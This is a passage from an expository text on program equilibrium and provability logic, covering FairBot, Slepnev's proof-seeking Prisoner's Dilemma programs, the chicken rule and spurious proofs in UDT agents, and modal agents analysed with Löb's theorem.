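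Howard proposed comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the rest of the code can vary. He also described two programs, P and Q, that recognise each other but not themselves. Nakayama generalised Howard's program to recognise a wider class of related programs, given a computable test of which programs are related. Another option is to give each program a list of acceptable opponents. LaVictoire and colleagues object that two programs can then cooperate only if their programmers anticipated each other. No test can accept exactly the programs that behave like one's own, because no machine can decide in general whether two programs always behave alike.

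### Slepnev's puzzle

In *AI cooperation in practice*, a puzzle posted on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Slepnev (2010) suggested that the programs could look for a proof that they will act alike instead of checking that their texts match. Programs A and B each have access to both source codes. Each searches for a proof that A and B return the same value, returns 1 (cooperate) if it finds one, and otherwise returns 0 (defect). The programs may use different theories and different limits on proof length. Slepnev set A's limit at 3^^^^3, which takes six characters to write but is too large to write out in ordinary digits. He asked what A and B return.

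Slepnev was trying to formalise a strategy he credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky: cooperate if and only if you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do. He wrote that, until then, the only known way to make it work was to compare source codes. He thought that A and B would cooperate, but warned that he had been studying the subject for only four days and that his proof might be wrong.

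Let E be the sentence "A and B return the same value". If both programs fail to find a proof of E, both defect by returning 0, which makes E true but does not guarantee that either program can prove it. A reader argued that because E would be true in this case, both programs must return 1. Slepnev replied that this confuses truth with provability.

The answer is easy if both searches use PA and have no length limit. Let a be "A cooperates", b be "B cooperates", and E be a ↔ b. The programs' definitions give a ↔ □E and b ↔ □E. PA proves both equivalences, so it proves E. Both programs then find a proof of E and cooperate. This argument doesn't need Löb's theorem. The programs can be written quite differently and still act alike, because they cooperate under the same condition.

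When the theories differ, A cooperates if its own theory proves E, and B cooperates if *its* theory proves E. We cannot assume, within either theory, that a proof in one guarantees a proof in the other. Slepnev handled this by considering only statements that both theories prove. He posted the argument on a wiki page under his username, Cousin it. The argument follows the proof of Löb's theorem, but gives each proof a length limit from a fast-growing sequence n₁, …, n₆, all of which must stay below the two programs' own limits. In the table, Pᵢφ means "A's theory and B's theory each have a proof of φ of length at most nᵢ".

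| Step | Both theories prove | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (P₁ψ → E) | Diagonal lemma, which supplies ψ |
| 2 | P₆E → E | The code of A and B |
| 3 | ψ → (P₁ψ → E) | Step 1, left to right |
| 4 | P₂(ψ → (P₁ψ → E)) | Step 3 has a proof in both theories |
| 5 | P₁ψ → P₃(P₁ψ → E) | Joining a proof of ψ to the proof in step 4 |
| 6 | P₁ψ → (P₄P₁ψ → P₅E) | Joining proofs again |
| 7 | P₁ψ → P₂P₁ψ | Checking a given proof is a finite computation |
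| 8 | P₁ψ → P₅E | Steps 6 and 7, since n₂ < n₄ |
| 9 | P₁ψ → E | Steps 8 and 2, since n₅ < n₆ |
| 10 | ψ | Step 9 and step 1, right to left |
| 11 | P₁ψ | Step 10 has a proof in both theories, if n₁ is large enough |
| 12 | E | Steps 9 and 11 |

Only step 2 depends on what the programs do. If both theories prove E within n₆ symbols, both searches succeed, both programs return 1, and E is true. Each theory can prove this implication from the programs' code. Steps 8 and 11 then give P₅E, which states that both theories prove E within n₅ symbols. If the theories are sound, those proofs exist and are within both programs' limits, so both programs find one and cooperate.

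An added comment makes no difference to this argument, as long as step 2 still has a short proof. In *Loebian cooperation, version 2*, Slepnev (2012) made this precise by defining a set of programs that cooperate with one another. A program in the set must never cooperate with an opponent that defects against it, and there must be a short proof that it cooperates with any opponent whenever the theory proves, within a certain length, that the two act alike. The equality-seeking program qualifies whatever its coding style, and so do programs that search slightly longer proofs or use stronger theories.

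### Do the proofs stay within the limit?

One of Slepnev's readers worried about step 11, which requires the proof of ψ to be no longer than n₁. Because ψ mentions n₁, raising n₁ might lengthen the proof. If the proof always grew at least as fast as n₁, no choice of n₁ would be large enough, and allowing the programs longer searches would not help.

Slepnev said he had only "a very rough" answer. The proof's length depends on how many symbols are needed to describe its numbers, and a short expression can describe a huge number. Suppose, for illustration, that the proof takes 10,000 + 100 × log₂ n₁ symbols. If n₁ = 20,000, the proof takes about 11,400 symbols, so it fits. This assumes that the theory's notation is reasonably compact and that every step in the table has a short enough proof.

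The 2012 version stated a bounded form of Löb's theorem without writing out the proof. A reader pointed out that a theory could have a very inefficient way of writing proofs, and Slepnev agreed that he would need an explicit assumption to rule this out. Critch published a rigorous bounded version in 2016. Slepnev's argument for the 2010 puzzle was therefore plausible but had a gap at step 11.

Nobody expected to run these programs. Slepnev guessed that the proof they needed might be about 10,000 symbols long. A reader estimated that a home computer could search all proofs of up to about 50 symbols, a worldwide network up to 100, and a computer the size of the universe up to 500. A program could try promising proofs first and run the full search only if they failed, but this would not help against DefectBot, because the program must check every string up to its limit before defecting.

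### The equality-seeker against DefectBot

Now give the equality-seeking program A an unbounded search through the proofs of PA, and let it play DefectBot. Let a be "A cooperates with DefectBot". PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that the two act alike amounts to a proof that A defects. A therefore cooperates if and only if PA proves that it defects:

a ↔ □¬a.

This is the equation for a search that looks for a proof of its own failure. We used the chain of worlds to find its solution, □⊥, which can also be derived directly in PA.

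1. Suppose a. Then □¬a, by the equation.
2. If PA proves ¬a, it also proves that it does, so □□¬a.
3. PA knows that □¬a implies a. From □□¬a it therefore follows that □a.
4. PA now proves both a and ¬a, so □⊥.
5. Conversely, if PA is inconsistent it proves everything, including ¬a, and then a holds by the equation.

Hence PA proves a ↔ □⊥. Since PA is consistent, a is false and A defects. But ¬a is equivalent to Con(PA), so PA cannot prove that A defects. If it could, A would find the proof and cooperate, and PA would have proved something false.

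A and DefectBot therefore act alike. A is searching for a proof of this, and it defects only because PA cannot prove it. A's search never stops, so "defects" here again means that the sentence "A cooperates" is false.

The same question came up in the discussion of the 2010 puzzle, where readers called DefectBot "Defection Rock". Slepnev argued that A defects, because if it cooperated, it must have proved the false statement that its action equals DefectBot's, and its proof checker would be wrong. A reader objected that this proof is much shorter than 3^^^^3 symbols, so A ought to find it and cooperate. Slepnev answered that his argument assumes A's proof checker never accepts a proof of anything false, which A can neither assume nor prove.

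The programs in the puzzle had length limits, so PA *can* prove that A defects, by going through every string that A checks. Suppose A's budget is k symbols. If PA had a proof within that budget that A and DefectBot act alike, A would find it and cooperate, and PA would have proved a falsehood. Every such proof is therefore longer than k symbols. A proof that A defects can be shorter than this only by the few symbols needed to add that DefectBot defects too.

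Against CooperateBot, the equation becomes a ↔ □a, because CooperateBot always cooperates and so the two act alike exactly when A cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA proves a, so A cooperates and gets 2, although it could safely defect and get 3. The table compares the three opponents when A's search is unbounded.

| Opponent | Equation for a | A's action | Does PA prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another equality-seeker using PA | a ↔ □(a ↔ b) | Cooperates | Yes |
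| CooperateBot | a ↔ □a | Cooperates | Yes |
| DefectBot | a ↔ □¬a | Defects | No, but PA+1 does |

Now suppose that a third agent, X, will cooperate with A only if it can prove that A defects against DefectBot. The purpose of this condition might be to avoid rewarding programs that cooperate with everyone. If X searches the proofs of PA, it will never find a proof that A defects against DefectBot. Nor will it find a proof that A cooperates with DefectBot, since that is false. X therefore refuses to cooperate with A, even though A does defect against DefectBot. X would also refuse to cooperate with FairBot, because FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, which is again equivalent to □⊥.

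X would not have this problem with the copy program, because comparing DefectBot's text with the copy program's own text is a finite computation, so PA proves that the copy program defects against DefectBot. The equality-seeker can cooperate with programs that the copy program would reject because of a differing comment, but PA cannot prove that the equality-seeker defects against DefectBot.

X can solve its problem by searching the proofs of PA+1 instead. PA+1 has Con(PA) as an axiom, so ¬a follows from the equivalence a ↔ □⊥. To prove that X's check fails for some other opponent, such as CooperateBot, a fourth agent would need a theory stronger than PA+1, and PA+2 is enough in that case.

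## 2011 to 2014: two agents that differ only in the order of their searches

FairBot and Slepnev's equality-seeker each look for a proof of one fixed sentence and are programmed to cooperate if they find it. In 2011, Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov designed a more general agent that reads a description of its situation, proves what each action is worth, and takes the best one. It cooperates with an exact copy of itself, although nothing in its code favours cooperation. But it makes no choice when it faces an agent that differs only in which of two proofs it looks for first.

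### An agent that proves what its actions are worth

Slepnev described the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). UDT is updateless decision theory, a family of proposals for situations where the outcome depends on what an agent's algorithm would decide, as well as on what the agent physically does. In the model, the world is a program U that returns a payoff. The agent is a program A that U can call, perhaps more than once, and A has the source code of both programs.

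A can also consult an oracle, an imaginary device that always correctly reports whether PA proves a given sentence. An unbounded search that finds no proof runs forever, but the oracle answers "no", so A can act on the failure. The oracle doesn't make PA stronger, so PA still cannot prove that any "no" answer is correct.

A follows three steps.

1. For each possible action a in turn, ask whether PA proves that A will not take a. If it does, take a at once.
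2. For each action a, look for a payoff u such that PA proves "if A takes a, then U returns u". If some action has no such u, halt without choosing.
3. Take the action with the highest u.

Step 1 is the *chicken rule*, which Slepnev called playing chicken with the universe. Under this rule, the agent does whatever it has just proved it will not do. The rule is there because of step 2.

### Proofs that make themselves true

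The sentence "if A takes a, then U returns u" is an ordinary if-then sentence of arithmetic, so if A does not take a, it is true for every u. If PA can prove that A does not take a, it can also prove the sentence for every u. A proof obtained this way is *spurious*. It is a valid proof of a true sentence, but it contains no information about what U would return if A took a.

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) shows how an agent without the chicken rule can fail in the "5-and-10 problem". A chooses between two actions, and U returns 5 for a₅ and 10 for a₁₀. Suppose A tests possible payoffs one at a time, starting with 5 for a₅ and 0 for a₁₀, and PA can prove that A does this.

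1. Suppose PA proves that A takes a₅.
2. PA then proves that A does not take a₁₀, and therefore proves "if A takes a₁₀, then U returns 0".
3. A tests 0 first, so it credits a₁₀ with 0. It credits a₅ with 5, and so it takes a₅.
4. PA can reproduce this reasoning. It therefore proves that if "A takes a₅" is provable, then A takes a₅.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that A takes a₅.

A gets 5 when it could have had 10. PA has proved nothing false, because A's low estimate of a₁₀ keeps it from taking a₁₀, which makes the estimate vacuously true. If the starting values were chosen the other way round, similar reasoning would show that A takes a₁₀, so this agent's action depends on the order of its search.

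Slepnev built a more deliberate trap in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), crediting Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. U now returns 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. The agent A receives a proof from a separate program Q and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, A takes that action. Let X be the sentence "if A takes action 1, U returns 5, and if A does not take action 1, U returns at most 5". Q looks only for a proof of X.

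If X is provable, Q finds a proof, A accepts it and takes action 1, and U returns 5. Both halves of X are then true, the second because A took action 1. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. A checks every step of the proof it receives, finds no error, and gets 5. As Nesov remarked in the discussion, Q differs from a normal proof search only in rejecting ordinary proofs.

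An agent like Q could arise by accident. Slepnev imagined adding a long calculation to the branch of U that returns 10. Any genuine proof about that branch must work through the calculation, but a spurious proof in favour of action 1 can skip it. A search that starts with the actions likely to have shorter proofs might therefore find the spurious one first. If the long branch returned 0 instead, the same agent might take the right action for a bad reason.

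### What the chicken rule blocks

If PA proved that A would not take some action, step 1 would make A take such an action, and PA would have proved something false. PA is sound, so it proves no such sentence, and A always reaches step 2. The proofs that misled the agent in the 5-and-10 problem all relied on a proof that A would not take a₁₀, and no such proof now exists.

It also follows that PA proves at most one payoff for each action. If it proved both "if A takes a, U returns 5" and "if A takes a, U returns 10", it would prove that A does not take a.

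Nesov had arrived at the rule in April 2011, in the form "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Before that, Slepnev had used searches with a length limit, but he disliked having to write an arbitrary number into the agent. Readers of the 2011 post suggested other filters, such as rejecting "if A takes a, U returns u" as spurious if PA has a shorter proof that A does not take a. Slepnev answered that he could defeat this filter by tampering with the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee would depend on the exact order in which the agent lists proofs, which he had no formal way to reason about.

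The chicken rule prevents PA from ever proving which action A takes, since a proof that A cooperates would also yield a proof that A does not defect. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a PA proof that its opponent cooperates, so it will never cooperate with A.

### Two lemmas on Newcomb's problem

Slepnev tested the agent on Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts 1,000 in the first of two boxes, and puts 1,000,000 in the second only if it predicts that the agent will take just that box. The agent can take the second box alone (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). In Slepnev's program the predictor calls A to make its prediction, so it is always right.

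**Lemma 1.** PA proves that if A takes action 1, U returns 1,000,000, and that if A takes action 2, U returns 1,000. Both statements follow from the code of U, without using the code of A.

**Lemma 2.** PA proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it proved, for example, that action 1 gives 42. Together with Lemma 1, this would prove that A does not take action 1. The chicken rule would then make A take action 1, and PA would have proved a falsehood.

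So A finds exactly two payoffs, compares 1,000,000 with 1,000, and takes the second box alone. PA cannot prove Lemma 2, whose proof assumes that PA is sound, but a stronger theory can.

The argument also works when U is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players are A. Again, the proof in PA doesn't require analyzing A, because both players' actions are outputs of one program on the same input and are therefore equal. The payoff table then gives "if A cooperates, A gets 2" and "if A defects, A gets 0", which take the place of Lemma 1. The proof of Lemma 2 works as before, so A cooperates. Two FairBots also cooperate, but in their case PA proves that they will. Here PA proves only that the two copies act alike, and each copy chooses to cooperate by comparing 2 with 0.

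*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a version with no separate chicken rule. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, checks the actions in turn. It takes the first action that PA proves would lead to that outcome. If PA proved that the agent will not take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. Because PA is sound, the agent would not take that action, so it would take another that PA had proved to lead to the best outcome, and the spurious proof would do no harm.

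This protection applies only when an agent reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein used the same procedure to find the best action for a different program, which always picks "low" from "high", "medium" and "low". PA easily proves that this program does not pick "medium". So if the procedure checks "medium" before "high", it concludes that "medium" gives the top payoff.

### Two checks in a different order

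Step 1 does not specify which action the agent should ask about first. A reader of the 2011 post asked what A would do if PA proved that A would take neither of its two actions. The reply was that A would take whichever it checked first, but that the order doesn't matter, because this could happen only if PA were unsound.

That reasoning is about what A does, but the agent's decisions depend on what PA can prove, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. Slepnev came close to this difficulty while working on a reader's question about an opponent with different code. Let P be the sentence "A takes a", where a is the action A checks first.

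1. If PA proves ¬P, then A takes a, so P is true.
2. PA can verify this, so if PA proves ¬P, it also proves P.
3. Hence PA proves □¬P → □⊥.

Conversely, if PA is inconsistent, it proves ¬P for every agent of this kind. PA therefore proves that if one player's first check succeeds, so does every other player's. Slepnev's lemma establishes that if one player plays chicken, they all do, but not that they take the same action when they do.

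In March 2013 a LessWrong user called Karl used this gap to construct a counterexample. Let A and A′ be two copies of the agent that make the same two checks in opposite orders. A first checks for a proof that it will not defect, and then for a proof that it will not cooperate. They play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, except that if either halts without choosing, both get 0.

PA has a model in which PA is inconsistent, so every sentence counts as "provable" there. Each agent's first check therefore succeeds in this model, so A defects and gets 3, while A′ cooperates and gets −1. Every theorem of PA is true in this model, so PA does not prove that A and A′ act alike. For the same reason, the only payoff PA could prove for A's defecting is 3, and the only one it could prove for A′'s cooperating is −1.

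It follows that A makes no choice.

1. Suppose A does choose. The chicken rule never applies, since PA is sound, so A must have found a payoff for each action.
2. The payoff it found for defecting is 3. The one it found for cooperating is at most 2, because a higher figure would amount to a proof that A does not cooperate. So A defects.
3. PA is sound, so A really does get 3. This means that A′ cooperates.
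4. A′ can cooperate only if it found a higher payoff for cooperating than for defecting. But for cooperating it can have found only −1, and for defecting it cannot have found less than 0. So A′ does not cooperate.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. A therefore halts at step 2 of its program without choosing.

The chain of worlds shows the full outcome, including what happens to A′. At world n, a search succeeds if its target is true at all the worlds before n. The table gives both players' actions at each world. The last row holds from world 3 on, so it gives the actual result.

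| World | A against A | A′ against A′ | A against A′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| 1 | C, C | D, D | C, D |
| 2 | C, C | C, C | D, D |
| 3 and later | C, C | C, C | neither chooses |

World 0 is the model in which PA is inconsistent, and each agent acts on its first check. At world 1 the first check fails and the second succeeds, so each agent does the opposite of what it did at world 0. From world 2 on, the chicken rule no longer applies and the agents compare payoffs.

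In the first two columns, both players make the same move at every world. Defecting therefore always yields 0 and cooperating always yields 2, so each agent finds proofs of both payoffs and cooperates with its copy. In the last column, A gets 3 when it defects at world 0 but 0 when it defects at world 2, so PA doesn't prove any single payoff for defecting. The same happens for A′ at worlds 1 and 2. PA does prove that cooperating yields −1 for both agents, because each cooperates only at a world where the other defects.

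A and A′ have the same goal, theory, oracle and payoffs, and each cooperates with its own copy. An outside observer applying the symmetry argument would expect them to act alike, and in a sense they do, since both halt. But neither agent can use this fact, because PA cannot prove it.

Agreeing on the order of the two actions would solve this case, but it's hard to see how to solve the general one. One proposal was to drop the separate checks and let the agent read through the theorems of PA until it finds one of the form "A will not take a", then take a. But two agents may list the theorems in different orders. Without a PA proof that the first such theorem on each list concerns the same action, there is again a model of PA in which the agents act differently.

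Another proposal abandoned the chicken rule and looked for lower bounds of the form "if A takes a, U returns at least u". The agent would take the action with the highest provable bound, or report an error if there was no highest. If PA proves that this agent reports an error, then PA proves that it takes no action, and so proves every bound for every action. There is then no highest bound, so the agent reports an error. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the agent always reports an error.

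### How much sameness the result needs

Slepnev had claimed the result only for identical agents. When a reader asked in 2011 about other opponents, he replied that he had no good solution. After the counterexample, he described the open question as whether you should cooperate with a copy of yourself that has an innocent-looking change, even though you can't prove that it won't exploit you. He thought that UDT was fundamentally a single-player theory, in which the player looks for exact copies of their own reasoning in the world, and that games between different players probably needed a new idea.

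In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, its originators had already graded the cases:

| Players' algorithms | Players' payoffs | Assessment in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Identical | Trivial with an oracle |
| Different | Identical | Moderately difficult |
| Different or identical | Different | Very difficult, with "no foothold at all" |

They added that their solutions for different algorithms worked only because those solutions favoured one outcome in advance. FairBot, for example, can respond to finding a proof only by cooperating. An agent that weighs its options without such a bias has to establish how the other player's action depends on its own.

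A reader proposed testing the agent, A, against B, an equality-seeker. Slepnev argued that A would halt and B would defect, but withdrew the argument after the reader found a fatal mistake in it. The chain of worlds shows that his answer was still right. A and B act differently at world 0 if A first checks for a proof that it will not defect, and at world 1 if A first checks for a proof that it will not cooperate. In either case PA cannot prove that they act alike, so B defects. A defects at one world where B cooperates and at another where B defects, so it cannot prove a particular payoff for defecting, and it halts.

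### Agents that know their own search order

The 5-and-10 problem raised a different question about order, namely which orders are harmless when an agent without a separate chicken rule tests possible payoffs in a known order. Benson-Tilsen answered it for a simple class of agents. For each action, the agent tests possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves for that action. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The result assumes that the payoff depends only on the action and that the world is transparent, meaning PA can prove what each action really leads to.

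Let uᵢ be the payoff that action i actually leads to, and fᵢ the first payoff the agent tests for that action. The agent always records either uᵢ or fᵢ. If PA proves any payoff for action i other than uᵢ, it has refuted action i. It therefore proves every payoff for that action, and the agent records fᵢ.

Action k *dominates* action i if uₖ and fₖ are both higher than fᵢ. An action is *safe* if it dominates every action that is really better and no action that is really worse dominates it. The agent's numbering of the actions breaks ties. Benson-Tilsen proved that exactly one action is safe and that the agent takes it.

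The proof is by contradiction and uses Löb's theorem. Suppose the agent takes k, although some better action i is not dominated by k. The agent cannot have recorded uᵢ, or it would have preferred i, so it must have recorded a spurious fᵢ that is lower than uₖ. Since k does not dominate i, fₖ must be lower than fᵢ. If PA proved that the agent does not take k, the agent would record fₖ for k and the higher fᵢ for i, and so would not take k. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent does not take k. This is a contradiction, because PA is sound and the agent does take k. A similar argument shows that no worse action dominates k.

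In the 5-and-10 problem, three choices of starting value give the following results.

| First payoff tested for a₅ | First payoff tested for a₁₀ | Payoffs recorded | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 and 0 | a₅ |
| 0 | 5 | 0 and 10 | a₁₀ |
| 11 | 11 | 5 and 10 | a₁₀ |

The second agent gets 10, but only because a spurious proof happened to count against the worse action. The third agent tests an impossibly high payoff first, and every payoff it records is correct. If PA proved that this agent would not take some action, the agent would credit that action with 11 and take it despite the proof. This is another form of the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen showed that if a designer knows only the available actions and the possible payoffs, the only search order that guarantees the best result is one that starts every action at or above the highest possible payoff.

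He had some reservations about this, because an agent that plays chicken sabotages its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could edit its code. The rule also adapts poorly to agents that reason with probabilities, because taking any action that has probability 0 may only raise its probability to something infinitely small.

The theorem does not help A and A′. Both already play chicken, the strategy it supports, but their world is not transparent, because A's payoff from defecting depends on what A′ does, and PA cannot settle what A′ does if A defects.

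### Reasoning from models in which PA is inconsistent

Even when the agent finds a payoff for every action, the payoffs may be intuitively wrong. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein proposed a test for whether an action really leads to an outcome. It does if PA proves that taking the action implies the outcome and does not prove that the agent will not take the action. If every action leads to some outcome by this test, the agent described by Soares and Fallenstein takes the action with the best outcome.

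Fallenstein then found a problem that passes this test, but on which Slepnev and Nesov's agent still fails to get the best outcome. Action 2 always gives a middling outcome. Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it gives the worst. Since PA is sound, any agent that takes action 1, such as a program that always does so, gets the best outcome, but their agent takes action 2.

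The chain of worlds explains why. If the agent checks action 1 first, it takes action 1 at world 0, where PA "proves" that it does not, and so gets the worst outcome. At world 1 the second check makes it take action 2. In these two worlds action 1 leads only to the worst outcome and action 2 only to the middling one, so the agent takes action 2 from world 2 on. If it checks action 2 first, its actions at worlds 0 and 1 are swapped, but it still takes action 2 from world 2 on. In either case PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets the worst outcome", because the agent takes action 1 only in models where the chicken rule makes it do so, and the penalty applies there.

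Fallenstein noted that the argument fails for agents that search a stronger theory. For an agent with an explicit chicken rule, the result can then depend on the order of its checks. Suppose the agent searches for proofs in PA+1, while the penalty still depends on what PA proves. On the chain, a PA+1 search excludes world 0.

| World | Checks action 1 first | Checks action 2 first |
|---|---|---|
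| 0 | action 1, worst | action 2, middling |
| 1 | action 1, best | action 2, middling |
| 2 | action 2, middling | action 1, worst |
| 3 and later | action 1, best | action 2, middling |

One agent checks action 1 first and takes it at world 1. PA does not prove there that the agent won't take action 1, so PA+1 proves that action 1 leads to the best outcome. The other agent checks action 2 first and does not take action 1 until world 2. By then PA "proves" that it never will, so PA+1 proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome. Here the order of the two checks changes what an agent does even without a second player.

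## 2013 to 2015: agents described in provability logic

Agents A and A′ got stuck because each tried to work out how the other's action depended on its own. FairBot avoids this by looking for a single fact about its opponent. In April 2013, a month after Karl's counterexample, Barasz and colleagues returned to programs like FairBot at a workshop in Berkeley and described each one by a formula of provability logic. This made it possible to calculate what two such programs do against each other.

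The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hosted the workshop. Patrick LaVictoire, one of the six authors, later wrote an introduction to Löb's theorem for MIRI's readers. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that the theorem keeps coming up in this research because it illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

### Modal agents

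Write C(X, Z) for the sentence "X cooperates with Z". FairBot's definition is then C(FairBot, Z) ↔ □C(Z, FairBot), for every opponent Z. A *modal agent* is a program with a definition of this general form. More exactly, X is a modal agent if there are a formula φ and a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

C(X, Z) ↔ φ(C(Z, X), C(Z, Y₁), …, C(Z, Yₙ)),

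with every letter of φ inside a □. X therefore acts on what PA can prove about how its opponent treats X and the programs on X's list. An agent with an empty list has rank 0, and an agent of rank k can list only agents of lower rank. This prevents an endless regress of agents that consult each other.

| Agent | Cooperates with Z if and only if | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ (a fixed true sentence) | 0 |
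| DefectBot | ⊥ | 0 |
| FairBot | □C(Z, FairBot) | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □C(Z, PrudentBot) ∧ □(Con(PA) → ¬C(Z, DefectBot)) | 1 |

Without the boxes, the equations could have more than one solution, or none. Suppose a program cooperated if and only if its opponent did, with no mention of proof. Two copies would give the equations a ↔ b and b ↔ a, which mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy. If one program instead did the opposite of its opponent, the equations would have no solution. LaVictoire and colleagues point out this defect in an earlier scheme by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, whose programs condition directly on each other's output.

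When every letter in the equations is inside a box, the fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. To find out what X and Y do to each other, we write down the equation for each player's action, then the equations for the matches against the programs on their lists, and so on. The ranks fall at each step, so the system is finite. The solution for each action contains no letters, so its truth value eventually stops changing along the chain of worlds, and that final value gives the action.

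The calculation is also quick. A sentence □A can change from true to false along the chain but never back, because □A is false in every world that comes after one where A fails. If the equations contain m boxes, there can be at most m such changes. Once all the boxed sentences have the same truth values in two successive worlds, they keep those values in every later world.

No general method can predict what two arbitrary programs will do, but one exists for modal agents. PA may still be unable to prove the answer, though LaVictoire and colleagues note that for any two agents in their paper, some theory PA+n can.

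### What a modal agent can and cannot tell apart

Barasz and colleagues proved that the actions of two modal agents depend only on their formulas. They also proved that a modal agent acts the same way against any two behaviourally equivalent programs. Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if PA proves, for each possible opponent, that they act alike against it. The copy program is therefore not a modal agent, since it cooperates with itself but defects against a logically equivalent program with a different text.

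A definition may also refer to proofs about the agent's own action, because the fixed-point theorem can eliminate such references. For example, Slepnev's equality-seeker, with an unbounded search through PA, has the equation a ↔ □(a ↔ b), where a means that the agent cooperates and b means that its opponent does. The solution is □b, as the following steps show.

1. If □b, then □□b. PA then proves both b and □b, so it proves that they are equivalent: □(□b ↔ b).
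2. Conversely, if □(□b ↔ b), then □(□b → b), and the formalised Löb's theorem gives □b.
3. So □b satisfies the equation for a. Solutions are unique, so PA proves a ↔ □b.

This is FairBot's definition, so the equality-seeker is equivalent to FairBot. The forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* notes this and asks whether every rank-0 agent that cooperates with itself and cannot be exploited is equivalent to FairBot. A reply shows that this is true of agents whose formulas have no box inside another box. It is false for the agent that cooperates if and only if □□b.

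The agent that Slepnev and Nesov designed also fits the definition if halting without a choice counts as defecting. Its two versions, A and A′, then have different formulas because they run their checks in different orders, and the order determines what the agent does when both checks succeed. Rewriting A in another programming language would not change its formula.

### FairBot against itself

Let a be the sentence that FairBot cooperates with itself. FairBot's definition gives a ↔ □a, so PA proves □a → a. By Löb's theorem, PA proves a, so FairBot finds the proof and both copies cooperate.

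This short proof relies on both players being the same program, which LaVictoire and colleagues call "a tidy logical accident". They therefore give a second proof for two FairBots that were written separately and may use different languages and different ways of encoding proofs as numbers. This second proof is the earlier argument about two searches that each look for a proof of the other's success.

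Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different theories. Suppose FairBot₁ searches for proofs in a theory T₁ and FairBot₂ searches for proofs in T₂. They cooperate with each other if there is a theory S such that Löb's theorem holds for S, T₁ and T₂ each prove everything S proves, and S can prove that they do. Let a be the statement "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and b the statement "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁".

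1. From the two programs' code, S proves that if T₁ proves b then a holds, and that if T₂ proves a then b holds.
2. S also proves that if S proves a ∧ b, then T₁ proves b and T₂ proves a.
3. Putting these together, S proves that if S proves a ∧ b, then a ∧ b.
4. By Löb's theorem for S, S proves a ∧ b.
5. T₁ and T₂ therefore prove it as well, so both searches succeed.

The two theories can contradict each other. LaVictoire and colleagues pair a FairBot that uses PA+1 with one that uses PA plus the axiom ¬Con(PA). No model satisfies both theories, but S can be plain PA, so the two programs cooperate. In contrast, when two searches each looked for a proof that the other would fail, one extra axiom was enough to give them opposite outcomes.

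### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

LaVictoire and colleagues call an agent *unexploitable* if no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. FairBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only after finding a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates, and PA is sound. FairBot therefore never gets −1. Two FairBots are therefore also a program equilibrium, since a player who switches to another program gets 3 only if FairBot cooperates with a defector.

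Levine states the assumption more narrowly, requiring only that PA prove nothing false about the outputs of the programs in question. LaVictoire, announcing the paper on LessWrong in 2013, asked only that the theory be consistent, but he was describing a FairBot with a limit on proof length. Consistency is enough if the opponent always halts. If such an opponent defects, PA can prove that it does by reproducing its finite computation, so PA would be inconsistent if it also proved that the opponent cooperates.

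When searches are unbounded, a FairBot can be exploited even if its theory is consistent. For example, a FairBot that uses PA plus ¬Con(PA) might face an opponent that searches PA for a contradiction and cooperates only if it finds one. The opponent never finds one, so it defects. But FairBot's theory includes the axiom that a contradiction exists, so FairBot proves that the opponent cooperates. FairBot therefore cooperates and gets −1. Two FairBots with an unsound theory can still cooperate with each other, but they lose their protection against other opponents.

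### The trouble with CooperateBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, although it could safely get 3 by defecting. Some readers may count this in FairBot's favour. LaVictoire and colleagues respond with a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could have mutated and put you in hospital, which would have given it a small chance of causing a large outbreak, but it didn't. These payoffs put you in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus, which is playing CooperateBot. Cooperating would mean going out and infecting your friends, and nobody thinks you owe the virus that for not mutating.

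LaVictoire worries that agents in the world don't come labeled. Anything that doesn't predict your actions can count as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, and he does not want a program "making concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on them". He makes an exception for beings whose welfare you care about, since your payoffs would then no longer be those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

No agent of rank 0 can fix this and still cooperate with FairBot. Let X be a rank-0 agent with formula φ.

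1. If FairBot cooperates with X, then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot.
2. PA then also proves that it proves this, which is exactly the condition for FairBot to cooperate with X. So PA proves that FairBot cooperates with X.
3. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. From X's position the two opponents now look the same: in both cases X's action is φ(⊤).
4. Since X cooperates with FairBot, it cooperates with CooperateBot.

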